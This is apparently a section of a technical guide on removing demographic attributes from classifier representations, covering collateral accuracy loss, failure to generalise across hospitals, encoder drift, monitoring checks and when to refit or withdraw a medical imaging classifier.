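Deng and colleagues, whose BiasFlow study appeared in October 2026, measured what else disappears when training suppresses an attribute. Their classifier predicts blond hair on CelebA. They added a penalty to its training that pulls together the average representations of men and women with the same hair colour. This changes the encoder, so it is not post-hoc debiasing, but it has the same target as erasing within each class. With group DRO as the base method, linear probes on the frozen encoder gave these accuracies:

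| Attribute | Correlation with sex | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth | 0.10 | 74.2% | 73.9% |
| Black hair | 0.11 | 85.9% | 82.5% |
| Attractive | 0.30 | 77.6% | 68.7% |
| Heavy make-up | 0.68 | 85.5% | 70.2% |
| Lipstick | 0.79 | 88.4% | 67.8% |
| Sex | 1.00 | 92.5% | 72.2% |

Accuracy on lipstick fell as much as accuracy on sex. This would not have been visible in the classifier's own results, because the penalty changed its worst-group accuracy by at most about a point when the researchers regrouped the test images by lipstick, make-up, attractiveness or youth.

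Correlation with the erased attribute is only a rough guide to how much erasure will harm other tasks. With a different base method, erasing sex lowered accuracy at detecting open mouths by 13 points, although that attribute has almost nothing to do with sex. An owner who shares representations therefore has to test the tasks that matter to the recipients, including those that seem unrelated. The test should use AUROC or give both attribute values equal weight, because a probe that always guesses "no" is highly accurate for a rare attribute, and plain accuracy can therefore hide a complete loss of information about it.

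The penalty made the encoder safer to reuse. A new head trained on skewed data reached 64.1% worst-group accuracy, compared with 40.7% for group DRO alone.

### Taking the layer to a new population

A classifier that treats groups equally at one hospital may not do so at another. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues trained 3,456 models, many with corrections for demographic shortcuts, on chest X-rays from Boston and tested them on scans from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. Several corrections worked well in Boston, with little loss of overall performance.

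The researchers checked whether models' fairness in Boston correlated with their fairness elsewhere, for 16 combinations of finding and attribute. The correlation was 0.98 for fluid around the lungs and age. For a collapsed lung and the combination of sex and race, it was −0.50, so models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere. Five of the 16 correlations were negative, and three were positive but weak.

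A model trained in California to recognise scans without disease wrongly cleared sick men and women equally often there. In Boston, its error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 for men. The shift between hospitals caused this gap, so there was no gap for a correction fitted in California to remove.

One result favours erasure. When data came from only one hospital, choosing the model whose representation revealed least about the attribute led to smaller gaps at other hospitals than choosing the model with the smallest gap at the original hospital. Adversarial training to remove the attribute also did better than the other corrections. The reported p-value of about 10⁻⁹³ overstates the evidence, because it is far too small for 42 settings and seems to come from comparing a thousand resamples of them. All of these corrections were made during training, and there appears to be no published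 test of a fitted erasure layer across hospitals.

Later work suggests that the problem persists in larger models. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* reports that, across five international datasets, a leading pretrained model for chest X-rays missed disease more often in female, younger and Black patients, and that these gaps were larger than those of radiologists. *The role of multimodality in clinical disease diagnosis*, a review, reports that most studies give only overall performance, so a buyer often can't learn of such gaps from the literature.

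*MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark for fairness in medical imaging, selects a model using data from one site and then tests it unchanged at another. This protocol also suits an erasure layer, provided the encoder, the layer, its strength and the threshold are all fixed before anyone looks at the new hospital's results. If the layer fails, the hospital can refit it on local data, but it then needs a second local sample to test the refitted layer.

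### New encoders and shifting correlations

A fitted layer works only with the encoder that produced its fitting data. Suppose a vendor updates the encoder in the two-feature example to output the same two features in the opposite order, and supplies a matching head. The old layer still deletes the second number, which is now the evidence about the label, so the head receives only the attribute. Accuracy becomes 84.1% in the aligned groups and 15.9% in the conflicting ones. The average is 77.3%, only seven points below its earlier value, so someone who monitored only the average might overlook the failure.

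Smaller encoder updates do less damage to the erasure. If the attribute's direction turns by an angle θ, an orthogonal projection fitted on the old direction leaves a fraction sin θ of the distance between the group means. If the means were originally 2 apart and the noise has variance 1 in every direction, a linear probe can reach 57% accuracy after a turn of 10 degrees and 69% after a turn of 30 degrees. A new scanner or patient population can also turn the direction, even if the encoder doesn't change.

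Continued training can also restore the original shortcut. Deng and colleagues trained corrected CelebA classifiers for 30 more epochs on the original skewed data. Worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 42.6% for group DRO and from 80.6% to 43.7% for DFR, the method that retrains the head on balanced data. Their penalty raised DFR's final accuracy on this measure to 63.5%, though results varied widely between runs, and it made little difference to group DRO. An owner should therefore treat the encoder as new after any fine-tuning, even if the data and task are the same.

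A change in the correlation between label and attribute does little harm if the layer makes the classifier equally accurate in every group, as a balanced fit does in the two-feature example. But a LEACE layer fitted on the skewed data relies on that correlation to cancel the attribute against the label. If the correlation later disappears, the two no longer cancel, and a probe can predict the attribute from the layer's output with 68% accuracy.

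### What to log

The owner should record the exact versions of the encoder, the preprocessing, the layer, the head and the threshold, together with the results of the acceptance tests for that combination. Some useful checks need neither labels nor attributes:

- Keep a fixed set of reference inputs with their representations and scores, and run them again every day and after every update. Any change beyond rounding error means that the encoder or the preprocessing has changed.
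- If the layer is a separate step at full strength, check its output. LEACE computes t = v·(x − μ)/s as its estimate of the attribute and subtracts t·a, so v·(r(x) − μ) must be zero for every input. Any other value means that the layer is off or damaged.
- Record the average and spread of t each week, along with the share of positive decisions. If these change while the reference inputs don't, the population has probably changed. For a protected attribute, t is a guess about an individual, so the owner should store only the totals.

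None of these checks measures accuracy, which requires a labelled sample with attributes. *A review of deep learning for brain tumor analysis in MRI* notes that scanner software, imaging protocols, workflows and patients can all change at a single hospital and reduce performance. One test before release is therefore not enough. Yang and colleagues recommend continuously monitoring both overall and per-group performance. The owner should plan early how to collect attribute labels again, especially in the EU.

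Small groups limit how quickly monitoring can detect a problem. If a hospital classifies 100 scans a day and the smallest group makes up 5% of them, it takes about seven weeks to collect the 246 examples needed to estimate an accuracy of 80% with a margin of error of 5 points. Confirming the diagnoses can add to the delay.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. Suppose the owner tests four groups every month and raises an alarm whenever accuracy is more than 1.96 standard errors below its expected value. Even if nothing has changed, the chance of at least one alarm in a year is 70%. A limit of three standard errors reduces this to about 6%, but real declines then take longer to detect. A reasonable compromise is to collect more data when the drop exceeds 1.96 standard errors and to act when it exceeds three.

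### When to refit or withdraw

| Signal | Response |
|---|---|
| The reference inputs give different representations | Stop the update, refit the layer and repeat all the tests |
| The estimates t or the share of positive decisions have shifted | Collect a labelled sample and measure every group |
| The group means have moved apart within a class | Refit on recent data with balanced groups |
| A group's accuracy is below the agreed floor | Suspend automatic decisions, then refit and test |
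| The floor is still out of reach after refitting | Withdraw the classifier |
| Someone wants to use the representation for a new purpose | Run the nonlinear, within-class and task tests first |

Switching off the layer after a failure is unsafe because it restores the classifier that failed the original audit. The owner should arrange another fallback, such as human review, before release. For a medical device, the changes that the regulator authorises in advance should include refitting.

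Withdrawal is also the right response if the owner can no longer test the layer. A vendor may stop providing representations, the conflicting groups may become too small to measure, or the law may no longer permit collecting the attribute. The population and the model may then have changed since the last accepted results, so those results may no longer apply.
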